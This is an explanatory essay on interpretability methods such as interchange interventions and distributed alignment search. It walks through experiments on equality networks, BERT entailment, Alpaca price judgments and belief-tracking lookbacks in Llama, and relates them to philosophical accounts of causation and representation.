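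Of the sixteen possible pairs of base and source, this is the only one on which swapping h₁ doesn't produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The IIA for that swap is therefore 15/16, or about 94 percent, which is less impressive than it sounds because the algorithm predicts no change in the answer for twelve of the pairs. Swapping something with no effect would score 75 percent. Only four of the swaps should change the answer, and the network gets three of them right. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues singled out swaps that should change the answer, which they called impactful, because little can be learned from the others about what the swapped activations do.

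The trouble is the map and not the algorithm. Turning the hidden activations back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates:

y₁ = h₁ cos 20° + h₂ sin 20°

y₂ = −h₁ sin 20° + h₂ cos 20°

These undo the first rotation, so y₁ equals the first input and y₂ equals the second. The base [0, 1] now has coordinates (0, 1) and the source has (1, 1). Copying y₁ from the source turns the base's coordinates into (1, 1). Rotating them forward again gives hidden activations of 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is

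0.60 + 1.28 − 1.80 ≈ 0.08

The network now outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts, and the outputs for the other fifteen pairs also match the algorithm's. The successful swap raised h₁ by 0.94 and h₂ by 0.34. The first input has its own state in this network, but that state is a direction across both units, like p in the earlier arithmetic example.

### Learning the rotation

The angle was easy to find because the researchers had put it there. In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation, and a layer with hundreds of units has far too many rotations to try in turn. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one by gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that also trains networks. Each adjustment goes through these steps:

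1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the activations h of one layer in each run.
2. Rotate both records with a matrix R, giving the new coordinates y = Rh.
3. Take the coordinates assigned to the high-level variable and replace the base's values with the source's.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the network, and let the run continue to the output.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm, compare the two outputs, and adjust R to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's.

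If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own set of coordinates, and a single test may swap in values from several sources. Over many pairs of a base b and a source s, the search looks for the R that minimises

Σ CE(network's output on b after the swap, algorithm's output on b after the swap)

where CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the answer the algorithm predicts.

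DAS changes only R and keeps the algorithm and the network's weights fixed, so it does not train the network to behave as the hypothesis requires. But it searches for activations that produce the predicted behaviour when swapped, and with a very large hidden layer it can find some even in a network that has learned nothing.

Before the search starts, the experimenter picks the algorithm, the layer, and the number of coordinates that each variable receives. She also has to know the right answer to every swap, so DAS can test a hypothesis but cannot supply one. Restricting the map to rotations is another choice. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so DAS can only find states that lie along straight, perpendicular directions. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network might store a variable along a curved surface, and that the fit would then be poor.

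### The task, and a network built to solve it

The main experiment uses a task called hierarchical equality. The input is a list of four objects, w, x, y and z, and the correct answer is

(w = x) = (y = z)

The answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. So it is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and "false" for (A, B, C, C). Psychologists use the task to test whether a person or an animal can compare relations as well as objects, and have given a version of it to chimpanzees.

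The natural way to solve the task is to decide whether the left pair matches, decide whether the right pair matches, and compare the two results. Geiger and colleagues (2025) wrote out the weights of a network that does this, which shows what the hypothesis means in terms of activations. The network encodes each of three shapes as two numbers. A pentagon is (0.012, −0.301), a square is (−0.812, 0.456) and a triangle is (0.682, 0.333).

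Four units in its first hidden layer respond to differences between w and x, and four others to differences between y and z. Let d_L be the sum of the four activations for the left pair, and d_R the sum for the right pair. Each sum is zero if its pair matches and positive if it does not. The later layers compute

s = |d_L − d_R| − (1 − ε)(d_L + d_R)

where ε is a small positive number, and the answer is "false" if s is above zero. If both pairs match, s is 0. If only one pair matches, s is ε times the other pair's difference, which is positive. If neither matches, s is negative. The answer is right in every case.

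In one example, the base input is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square). The left pair matches and the right pair differs by about 1.62, so s is about 1.62ε and the network answers "false". The source input is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), whose right pair matches. Copying the four right-hand units from the source sets d_R to 0 and changes the answer to "true". The algorithm predicts the same answer, since both pairs now count as matching. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 swaps for each pair and 531,441 for both pairs at once. The researchers checked all of these swaps by computer, and the equation held every time.

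The four left-hand units can hold several combinations of numbers, but the alignment map translates each combination into either "match" or "no match". If a swap replaces a large difference with a smaller one, the activations change but the answer must stay the same. An abstraction is therefore partly a claim about which differences in the network do not affect the result.

### What the trained network had learned

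In the 2023 experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained the network on 1.92 million examples instead of setting its weights by hand. A random list of numbers represented each object. The network had three hidden layers, with 16 units each in one version and 32 in another. After training, it answered every test question correctly. The test used objects that were not in the training data, so the network could not have succeeded by memorising which objects match.

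They compared three algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- One computes whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, and then compares the results.
- Another computes only whether the left pair matches, and works out everything else in the final step.
- The last stores only the identity of the first object, w, and leaves all the comparing to the final step.

These algorithms produce the same outputs, but we can distinguish them by swapping internal states between runs. Suppose the base input is (A, A, B, B) and the source input is (C, C, D, E). If the state copied from the source run represents whether the left pair matches, the answer should remain "true", because the left pair matches in both inputs. If it represents the first object, the network should behave as though it had received (C, A, B, B) and answer "false".

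For each algorithm, the researchers fitted rotations with different numbers of coordinates, starting each from three random settings and keeping the best. The table gives the highest IIA for each layer. The last two columns give first-layer results for maps that pair variables with whole units instead of rotated coordinates. Because "true" and "false" were equally common in the tests, guessing would score 0.50.

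| Algorithm | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Brute-force search over units | Closest map to DAS using units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| First object's identity | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The perfect score came from the 16-unit version with eight coordinates for each equality, so the two states together filled the whole layer. Swapping half of a layer is a large intervention, but the test was still demanding because that half had to carry the left pair's result and nothing that affected the right pair's. Much smaller states did nearly as well, scoring 0.97 with two coordinates for each equality and 0.88 with one.

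The researchers calculated these scores on the same swaps they used to fit the rotation. That would normally be a reason for caution, but it matters little here because a rotation in 16 dimensions has only 120 free parameters and could not have memorised the 640,000 examples used to fit it.

The fit gets worse in later layers, probably because the network has combined its two results by then. If the third layer holds only the final verdict, a swap can only transfer the source's verdict or keep the base's. But the algorithm's prediction depends on whether the source's left pair matches and whether the base's right pair matches. Neither verdict carries that information, so the score should fall to 0.50, and it roughly does.

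The experiment shows that DAS found a much better map than the unit-based methods did, but it doesn't establish that the states are spread over shared units, because an untested grouping of whole units might also work. The brute-force search tried only blocks of neighbouring units and scored 0.60, while the unit-based map closest to the DAS solution scored 0.73, so the search clearly missed better groupings. With 16 units, there are 12,870 ways to choose eight for the left pair. Checking them all would have taken under four hours at the researchers' reported speed of about one grouping a second.

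### Why "left equality only" is not a rival

An algorithm that computes only the left equality also fits the network, scoring up to 0.99. The two algorithms are compatible, because the second is the first with the variable for the right pair deleted and y and z feeding directly into the final step. Geiger and colleagues call this operation marginalization.

The fuller algorithm makes every prediction that the shorter one makes about swapping the left equality. If the fuller algorithm is true of the network, the shorter one must be true as well. The shorter one just doesn't specify how the network handles y and z. In the same way, "Alice went to talk to her assistant" is compatible with a longer account that also mentions the bus she took.

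This relation also exposes a weakness in the search. In the network with 16 units, the two-equality algorithm scored 1.00, but the best score for the left equality alone was 0.90. The rotation that worked for both equalities would have worked almost perfectly for the left one, since the tests of both included swaps of the left one by itself. DAS must have missed this solution. A low IIA is weaker evidence than a high one because gradient descent can get stuck.

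The result for the first object's identity is more convincing, as it stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 for every layer, network size and number of coordinates. It applies only to the hidden layers, because the first object has its own units in the input, and swapping those would pass the test trivially. By the first hidden layer, the network seems to have replaced the separate objects with the relations between them.

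### Looking inside the state

Even with a high score for the left equality, the state might contain the two objects, w and x, rather than their relation, and the network might compare them later. Replacing both objects with the source's would also replace their relation, so the output would change just as if the state held the relation itself.

To test for this, Geiger and colleagues froze the rotation they had found and learned a second one inside the left-equality state, looking for a state half the size that carried the identity of w. If the left-equality state held the two objects, they should have been able to swap one without the other. They could not, and the IIA was 0.50 or 0.51 in every setting. In the same paper, a language model that judged whether one sentence entails another did less well on this check.

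The failure to find w is expected, since DAS had already failed to find it anywhere in the layer. The state could still contain more than a "yes" or "no". In the handwritten network, the left-hand units record how much the two objects differ, which is not enough to recover w. The trained network may do something similar. Its state would still serve as "the left pair matches", because the size of the difference does not affect the answer.

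### How much of the 1990 demand this meets

Ramsey and colleagues asked their critics to show that discrete encodings are likely in networks that spread their information widely. The trained network is good evidence that training can produce such encodings. It has two states that one can describe in ordinary words and change separately, and simple ways of dividing up its units did not reveal these states. But one small network is not enough to show that such states are common, especially when its task divides naturally into two parts.

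The result also weakens the 1990 objection that a network has only one activation pattern at a time, whereas a person has many beliefs. A single pattern in the first hidden layer represents both equalities, in two sets of coordinates. The objection that activation patterns do not last still stands. "The left pair matches" describes only the current input, so representing it is more like noticing something than like believing for months that the hotel is closed.

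The task is also a poor model of Clouseau's situation because changing either equality while the other stays the same always changes the answer. The network therefore never relies on one pair without the other.

The small "and" network comes closer in this respect. On the input [0, 1], making V₁ true changes the answer to "true", while making V₂ false changes nothing, so the network answers "false" because of the first input. On [1, 0], it answers "false" because of the second input. In both cases, each hidden unit carries information about both inputs.

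On [0, 0], each false input is enough to make the answer "false", so the answer is overdetermined. Copying only y₁ or only y₂ from the source [1, 1] leaves the answer at "false", but copying both changes it to "true".

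## Language models judging entailment and prices

In the network that compared pairs of objects, the state for "the left pair matches" did not split into separate representations of the two objects. Geiger and colleagues ran the same check on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the corresponding state did split. That state passed the test for a variable encoding how two words are related, and nearly passed the test for one encoding the words themselves.

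### Taxis, cars and sitars

Geiger and colleagues took BERT, an early language model with 12 layers, and trained it further on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where one of the two words is more general than the other. BERT had to answer "entails" if the first sentence makes the second true, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car". Negation reverses the relation, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments". About half the pairs contain a negation. After training, BERT answered every test question correctly.

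The main hypothesis has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. The researchers used DAS to look for these variables in the 768 activations that BERT's last layer uses to compute its answer. The table gives the best IIA in each layer they tried.

| Algorithm | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and word entailment | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
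| Word entailment only | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identity of one word | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Identity of one word, inside the entailment state | – | 0.98 | – |

For the last row, they searched inside the entailment state for the identity of a single word. The IIA was 0.97 or 0.98 in every setting, compared with about 0.50 for the equality network. They concluded that what looked like a record of a relation was a "data structure" holding two words.

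These scores deserve more caution than those for the equality network. As before, the researchers computed them on the same swaps they used to fit the rotation, but a rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, and they fitted it to only 10,000 to 24,000 examples.

The word-identity score has a further weakness. The new word always came from another pair in the data, and was always more general or more specific than the word that stayed. Suppose the base pair is "dog" and "animal", and "poodle" replaces "animal". If "poodle" came from the pair "mammal" and "poodle", the answer should change to "neutral", because a dog need not be a poodle. But a mammal need not be a poodle either, so copying only the source's relation would produce the same answer. To separate the two readings, the new word has to stand in a different relation to its old partner than to its new one. "Mammal" from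 the pair "animal" and "mammal" would do, since dogs are mammals but not all animals are. The score on swaps of this kind alone would be much better evidence that the state holds words. (The example follows the paper's appendix, where the swapped word comes from the second sentence. The main text has the first.)

### Red targets and scarlet ones

Even if the state does hold two words, BERT could still have used a belief about entailment. Having "taxi" as the first word and "car" as the second is one way for the first to entail the second, much as scarlet is one way of being red. The two explanations therefore don't compete in the way that Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train do.

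The philosopher Stephen Yablo discussed such cases in 1992. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and no others. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. It seems better to say that the red colour caused her to peck than that the scarlet colour did, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red. Yablo's explanation is that a cause should be proportional to its effect. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, quotes his exact definition, which sets two conditions for a property C to be proportional to an effect:

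- If something more general than C had been present without C, the effect would not have happened.
- If C had been present without some more specific version of it, the effect would still have happened.

By Yablo's rule, BERT answered "entails" about the taxi because the first word entails the second, even if the state consists of two words. The explanation "the words were taxi and car" is too specific, because BERT would have given the same answer for "dog" and "animal". The explanation "one word is more general than the other" is too broad, because it also covers "car" followed by "taxi".

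A preference for general causes can go too far. Franklin-Hall (2016) objects in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that Woodward's account of causation recommends explanations that are either too detailed or so general that they are almost empty. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles its chin or stimulates its cerebellum. "There was a red target, or tickling, or stimulation" then fits the pecking better than "there was a red target", but it is less informative about what happened. The equivalent for BERT would be "the state was one that later layers turn into the answer 'entails'", which is true of any network that gives that answer.

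Woodward replies that the colour of the target and the tickling are separate variables. An experimenter can set either without the other, and a blindfold blocks the colour's effect on pecking but not the tickling's. Merging them into one variable loses this information. He also denies that a disproportionate causal claim must be false. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), he holds that "scarlet caused the pecking" is true but omits what happens with other reds. "Her pecking depended on the target having some colour or other" is false, because the pigeon ignores blue targets.

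Woodward introduces conditional irrelevance to say when detail can be left out. It applies to two sets of variables, one more detailed than the other, that both affect an outcome. The detailed set is irrelevant given the simpler one if, once interventions have fixed the simpler variables, no change to the detailed ones that is consistent with those values changes the outcome. For many purposes, the positions of a gas's molecules are nearly irrelevant in this sense given its temperature. BERT's perfect score for word entailment is evidence of the same relation, because many of the swaps replace one entailing pair with another without changing the answer.

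Woodward would therefore accept both descriptions of BERT. An explanation of the answer that mentions only entailment is no worse than one that mentions the words, though he does not say it is better. Whether the words are irrelevant also depends on what one wants to explain. They may affect how confident BERT is, and they certainly matter to someone who asks what would happen if only one of them changed. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on his account, allows for cases where only some lower-level details matter.

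List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, argue that a higher-level property can be a cause even when the physical state beneath it is enough to produce the effect. On their view, a cause is whatever makes the difference. According to Woodward, they hold that when a higher-level relation survives changes in the details beneath it, the higher-level causal claim is true and the lower-level one is false. This would imply that BERT answered "entails" because the first word entails the second, not because the words were "taxi" and "car".

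Woodward's verdict seems to fit best if both kinds of swap work, since each then reveals something true about the network. But none of these rules shows that BERT had worked out the relation by layer 9. If the state there holds two words, later layers still have to compare them. Geiger and colleagues tried to split the entailment state only in layer 9. The entailment variable also scored 1.00 in layer 11, where BERT may already have compared the words. BERT could have used the words first and the relation afterwards, just as Clouseau uses his belief about the train to conclude that the butler is lying, and then acts on that conclusion.

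It is also uncertain whether the variable represents entailment or only whether the second word is more general than the first. In this data, the first word entails the second exactly when the second is more general. A pair like "poodle" and "furniture" would separate the two, because "furniture" is the more general word but "poodle" does not entail it, and the data contains no such pairs. Franklin-Hall makes a similar point with a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan, which perfectly predicts whether a pigeon pecks at those two colours but gives no predictions for other colours.

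### A price between two bounds

The researchers had trained BERT on its task. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a larger model, Alpaca, without training it further. Alpaca has 7 billion parameters and was already trained to follow instructions. The prompt told it to say yes if an item's price was between two amounts, such as 2.00 and 6.00 dollars, and no otherwise, then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85 percent of the time.

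Ordinary DAS requires the experimenter to choose how many coordinates each variable gets, and Alpaca has 4,096 activations at every position in the text. Wu and colleagues therefore developed Boundless DAS, which learns the number along with the rotation. It starts with blurred boundaries between the variables' coordinates, so a swap mixes values from both inputs. The boundaries gradually sharpen during training. In successful runs, each variable ended up with 5 to 10 percent of the coordinates.

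They compared four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly. The last column shows roughly what a random rotation scores.

| Algorithm | What the swapped state stands for | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | That, and whether the price is below the upper bound | 0.86 | 0.50 |
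| Mid-point distance | The middle of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

One swap shows how the test can tell the algorithms apart. Suppose the base has a range of 2.00 to 6.00 and a price of 1.00, and the source has a range of 3.00 to 8.00 and a price of 9.00. The correct answer to both is "no", but the base price is below its upper bound and the source price is above its lower bound. If we copy the state for "above the lower bound" from the source into the base, the first two algorithms predict "yes", which neither input gives by itself. Copying the source's range or its mid-point should leave the answer at "no".

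The first two algorithms are compatible, as were "both equalities" and "left equality only" in the earlier experiment. The IIA of 0.90 exceeds Alpaca's accuracy because a swap sometimes replaces a faulty state with a better one. Alpaca must represent the range to answer at all, even though the score for the range itself is low. The researchers searched mainly from the first digit of the price onwards, and by then the model seems to have no single record of the range that they could move between runs.

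They also tested whether the states they found would still work in new prompts:

- They fitted a rotation using only the range 5.49 to 8.49 and tested it on 2.51 to 5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the old range and 0.95 on the new one. A state that meant "more than 5.49 dollars" would have failed here, so the state seems to record the result of the comparison.
- They put 20 irrelevant passages in front of the instruction. The IIA for both boundaries fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.
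- They asked for "True" or "False" in place of "yes" or "no". The IIA was again 0.83, and the fit got worse mainly in the last few layers at the final position, where the model is probably choosing which word to say.

These transfers are more convincing than the original scores, because a flexible search might find a state that works only for the prompts used to find it. Wu and colleagues still warn that a description of the model with a perfect score would be correct but might not be the only correct one.

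If the two-boundary algorithm is right, every "no" has exactly one reason, since a price cannot be both too low and too high. For a range of 2.00 to 6.00, Alpaca would reject a price of 9.00 because it is above the upper bound. This explanation holds only if the algorithm describes that particular run.

### From an average to a single answer

An IIA of 0.86 does not tell us whether it does. Suppose the algorithm described 85 percent of inputs perfectly, and every swap involving any other input succeeded half the time by chance. The IIA would be

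0.85² + (1 − 0.85²) × 0.5 ≈ 0.86

An algorithm that described exactly how Alpaca reached most of its answers could have the same score as one that was slightly wrong about every input. The IIA was still 0.71 on 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, so we cannot assume that the algorithm fails exactly where Alpaca makes mistakes.

As with Alice's desires, something that causes pecking in general may play no part in a particular peck, and Woodward thinks there is presumably a fact about which cause produced that peck. For Alpaca, an obvious first step is to hold the base input fixed and average only over sources, which measures how well the algorithm predicts changes to one particular answer. Two later methods go further by sorting the inputs into groups.

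Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained the small language model GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. In between, states for "the sum of the first two" and "the third number" fitted best, but neither fitted every input. The model seemed to have computed more of some sums than of others.

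They therefore let different algorithms describe different inputs. For each algorithm, they tried swaps between all pairs of the 1,000 possible inputs. They then took the largest group of inputs they could find within which the swaps met a required IIA, assigned it to the algorithm that fitted it, and repeated the process with the remaining inputs. They assigned any leftover inputs to a trivial algorithm that adds all three numbers in one step, which is always right but explains nothing. They call a hypothesis stronger when it leaves fewer inputs to the trivial algorithm.

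The clearest figures come from a second task, in which GPT-2 worked out the truth of expressions such as "not (not X and Y)" for 64 possible inputs. When Pîslar and colleagues required every swap to succeed, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs, but two combinations covered 75 and 88 percent. When they required an IIA of only 0.8, single algorithms covered all the inputs, so combining them added no coverage. In the addition task, too, combinations helped only at the stricter levels.

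This is more informative than an average, but we can't infer from an input's group which algorithm the network used on it. The procedure assigns an input that fits two algorithms to the one with the larger group, then removes it from consideration. A sum grouped under "the first two numbers are already added" may therefore have fitted "the third number is still separate" equally well. The procedure also selects inputs based on which swaps worked, so some may be in a group by luck.

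In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then look for large groups in which at least 98 percent of the possible links exist. To guard against luck, they test the groups on new inputs by training a classifier to predict which group an unseen input belongs to.

In one experiment, GPT-2 learned to compute "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a comparison between two symbols. A state in the middle of the network scored 0.78 as a record of the final answer. The inputs fell into two groups. In the first, A and B were never both true, so the answer was C, which is apparently what the state recorded. In the second, A and B were always both true. This group is less informative because every answer in it is "true", so no swap within it should change the answer. When C is also true, both parts of the formula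 make the answer true, and the grouping can't show which part produced it.

The same problem affects their experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, a larger language model that completed sentences about which language people speak in a given city. A state meant to carry the language had an IIA of only 14.3 percent, but about 98 percent within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the state separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general. Even this conclusion may be too strong, because a state with no influence on the answer would also pass the tests within each group. Swapping the language between two cities that share it should not change the answer.

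Their experiment with Gemma-2-2B-Instruct avoids this difficulty. The model read ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then a question such as "Who filled a cup?". The hypothesis was that it stores the position of the relevant sentence and uses it to look up the name. Only 24 percent of input pairs were exchangeable, but a large group emerged, consisting mostly of inputs about the first three sentences or the last. On new inputs, a classifier that knew only the sentence's position picked out a group with an IIA of 90 percent, and one that used features of the model's activations reached 98 percent. These successes are informative because a different position normally means a different name. A correct answer about the first sentence is therefore good evidence that Gemma found the name by its position, but position alone does not explain a correct answer about the fifth.

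## Stories in which two characters believe different things

Gemma could find who filled the cup by the position of the sentence that named him. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* that larger models seem to use a similar lookup to answer questions about what a character in a story believes. In their most informative experiment, the lookup hypothesis predicted an answer that the model would not give to either input alone.

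A typical story has Bob and Carla working in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what one character believes is in one of the containers. According to the prompt, characters form beliefs only about what they do or see, and the answer is "unknown" if a character has no belief about the container. Bob therefore believes the bottle contains beer, but the right answer to what he believes is in the cup is "unknown". Some stories also state whether each character can see what the other does.

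Prakash and colleagues tried 15 models, and only three were right more than 80 percent of the time both with and without the statements about who sees whom: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They ran their main experiments on Llama-3-70B, which scored 92 percent with the statements and 95 percent without. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model answered correctly, so the results don't explain why it sometimes fails.

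### Finding a drink by its place in the story

The hypothesised algorithm uses order labels, which record whether something is the first or second of its kind. It answers the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" in five steps:

1. Label the characters, containers and drinks by order. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each "second".
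2. Beside each drink, store its own label and the labels of the character and container that go with it.
3. When the question arrives, retrieve the labels of Carla and the cup, which are both "second".
4. Find the drink stored with that pair of labels, and fetch its label, "second".
5. Find the drink with that label, and fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of the last two steps a lookback. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of a label. One copy stays beside the stored information as its address, and the other goes where the model will need the information, as a pointer. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and brings the information forward. This may be a sensible way to process a story, since the question comes later and the model cannot work out every possible answer in advance.

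The published algorithm has no line for a character and container that do not belong together, so it does not explain how the model arrives at "unknown".

### Coffee, beer and tea

In the main experiment, the base input is the story above with the question about Carla and the cup, so the answer is "coffee". The source input asks the same question about a story in which Carla acts first and the drinks are new. She fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with something else. The answer to the source is "tea". The experimenters swap the activations at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The prediction depends on what those activations hold:

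| Content of the swapped activations | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The names "Carla" and "cup" | coffee |
| A pointer to the first drink | beer |
| The word for the drink | tea |

When Prakash and colleagues made the swap at any layer from 34 to 52, Llama output "beer". When they made it after layer 56, Llama output "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to hold a pointer in the earlier layers and replace it with the word between layers 52 and 56.

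"Tea" is weak evidence for the algorithm. In the last layers of any language model, the activations at this position determine the next word, so copying them transfers the source's answer regardless of how the model reached it. "Beer" is much stronger evidence because the swap cannot have copied it from the source story, where the word does not appear. Since the model answers "coffee" without the swap, the swapped activations must have changed which drink it retrieved from the base story.

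The story contains only two drinks, so a swap that merely damaged the path to "coffee" could leave "beer" as the most likely answer. Prakash and colleagues also ran the experiment on Qwen with three characters and three drinks, where damage alone would not favour the predicted drink over the other wrong one. The swaps again produced the predicted answers.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) suspected that models sometimes use a pointer to one specific word. When a swap made a model give the source's answer, "pie", they could not tell whether the swap had copied a pointer to "pie" or the word itself. They therefore changed the source so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the base. At the layer just before retrieval, the swap no longer produced the source's answer, as expected if it had copied a pointer to a word the base didn't contain. One layer later, the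 swap did produce "cod", so the model could give an answer absent from its input.

In another of Prakash and colleagues' experiments, both inputs have the answer "coffee". The source tells the same story as the base with its two sentences in reverse order. The experimenters replaced the activations at "beer" in the base with those at "beer" in the source, and did the same for "coffee". This kept the words but exchanged their order labels and addresses. The question still referred to the second character and container, whose labels were now stored with "beer". Llama output "beer", most reliably when the swap was between layers 33 and 38.

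A related experiment illustrates why Woodward's definition of a cause holds other variables fixed. Prakash and colleagues swapped the order labels where they originate, at the names and containers. This changes the pointers and the addresses together, so they still match and the answer should stay the same. The swap alone rarely changed "coffee" to "beer", but it did so in layers 20 to 34 when they froze the activations at the drinks, which contain the addresses.

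These swaps replaced all the activations at the chosen positions. Prakash and colleagues also searched for smaller subspaces that had the same effect, but the main result does not depend on that search, so a flexible alignment map cannot have produced it.

An experimenter could also use the method on a case more like Clouseau's. Suppose Bob and Carla had both poured coffee. The model's answer would then be "coffee" whichever drink it looked up, but the experimenter could replace one drink with tea after the model had formed its pointer. The answer should change only if the replaced drink was the one the model was using.

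### When Bob can see Carla

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer about what Bob believes is in the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues suggest that the model handles this with one more lookback. It creates a label at the sentence about who sees whom, keeps one copy there and sends another to the words that follow. When the two copies match, the model retrieves information about Carla and adds it to what Bob knows.

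The test used a base story in which one character cannot see the other's actions and a source story in which the character can. Swapping the activations of the sentence about seeing changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink in layers 10 to 23. Swapping the activations of the question and answer had this effect only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither swap worked alone, but doing both together worked from layer 10 onwards. This is what should happen if one swap changes only the address and the other only the pointer.

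A gradual transfer of information over layers 24 to 31 might leave a similar gap, so this evidence is weaker than the change from "coffee" to "beer". The experiments also don't show what the model retrieves. Prakash and colleagues think it is probably the order label of the character being watched, but this can't be confirmed using stories with only two characters.

### Longer stories

The same swaps had similar effects in the other two models. Prakash and colleagues also tested Llama-3-70B on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories that includes false beliefs. Details in these stories are harder to change one at a time, so the researchers could repeat only some of the experiments. In one, the base answer was "almond milk" and the source answer, from an unrelated story, was "thrilling plot". Swaps in layers 33 to 51 produced "oat milk", the other possibility in the base story, and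 swaps after layer 59 produced "thrilling plot". A pointer from one story can therefore work in an unrelated one. However, the subspaces that held the pointer in BigToM differed considerably from those in the restaurant stories. Prakash and colleagues call these results preliminary.

In stories with three characters, all three models could answer when nobody saw anybody else, but none could do so consistently when the story specified who saw whom. The three-character test of the algorithm therefore covers only the easier stories.

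A two-character story also makes lookup by position unusually easy, because everything in it is either first or last. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models on longer lists of facts such as "Ann loves ale". With 20 facts, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20 percent of Gemma-2-2B's answers. Many of the other answers came from nearby positions, as though the model had only an approximate record of position.

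The models made up for this by using the name in the question to find the word stored with it, or by using a pointer to one specific word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues told the three methods apart with a swap that gives a different answer for each. In the base list, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source list, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is what she loves. After the swap, the model answers "jam" if it uses a pointer to the second position, "ale" if it uses the name "Ann", and "pie" if it uses a pointer to the word itself.

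An algorithm that combined all three methods predicted the probabilities Gemma gave to the possible answers with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. An algorithm that used position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every answer as equally likely. This helps explain why position did not account for Gemma's correct answers about the fifth sentence in the earlier experiment. Prakash and colleagues' algorithm may be correct for two-character stories but describe only part of what a model does with twenty characters.

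### What the activations represent

Even in the short stories, it takes an argument to get from "these activations control the answer" to "these activations represent what Carla believes". Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when activations represent a property of the input:

- **Information:** The activations carry information about the property.
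- **Use:** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** The activations can get the property wrong.

Suppose the property is whether the answer is the first or second drink. The activations in layers 34 to 52 meet the criterion of use, since replacing them changes the answer as predicted. They must also carry information about the property, or replacing them could not have changed the answer so consistently.

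Misrepresentation is harder to establish. On Harding's test, a state misrepresents a property if correcting that state, and nothing else, improves the model's answer. This requires cases the model gets wrong, which Prakash and colleagues left out. An experimenter could take some of the 5 percent of stories that Llama fails, insert the right pointer, and check whether the answer becomes correct. Geiger and colleagues, in a later paper with Harding, say it is enough that an intervention can give a state the wrong value and thereby cause a wrong output. The change from "coffee" to "beer" meets that weaker standard.

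*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the criterion of misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. It also objects that Harding's criteria apply only relative to a task, which makes claims about representation less general. The BigToM results partly support Harding's approach, because pointers with the same role occupied different subspaces in the two sets of stories.

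It is also uncertain which property the activations represent. In the restaurant stories, the first character always fills the first container with the first drink. A pointer to the first drink, to the first sentence, or to the first character and container would therefore produce "beer" in the main experiment. Harding accepts that when two properties always occur together, there may be no fact about which one a state represents. A story that introduces Carla first but has Bob act first would separate some of these possibilities.

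A bigger problem is that nobody in the restaurant stories has a false belief. Carla believes the cup contains coffee, and it does. A model that looked up what she had poured into it, without considering her beliefs, would give the same answer. The difference between belief and fact matters only when the answer is "unknown", which the published algorithm does not cover.

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used prompts in which belief and fact conflict, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They used DAS to find a state that controlled the model's answer about Anna's belief. The same state controlled the answer about the real colour almost as well, with 87 to 95 percent of its full effect in the three main models. So the state holds a colour but does not determine whether the model treats that colour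 as believed or real.

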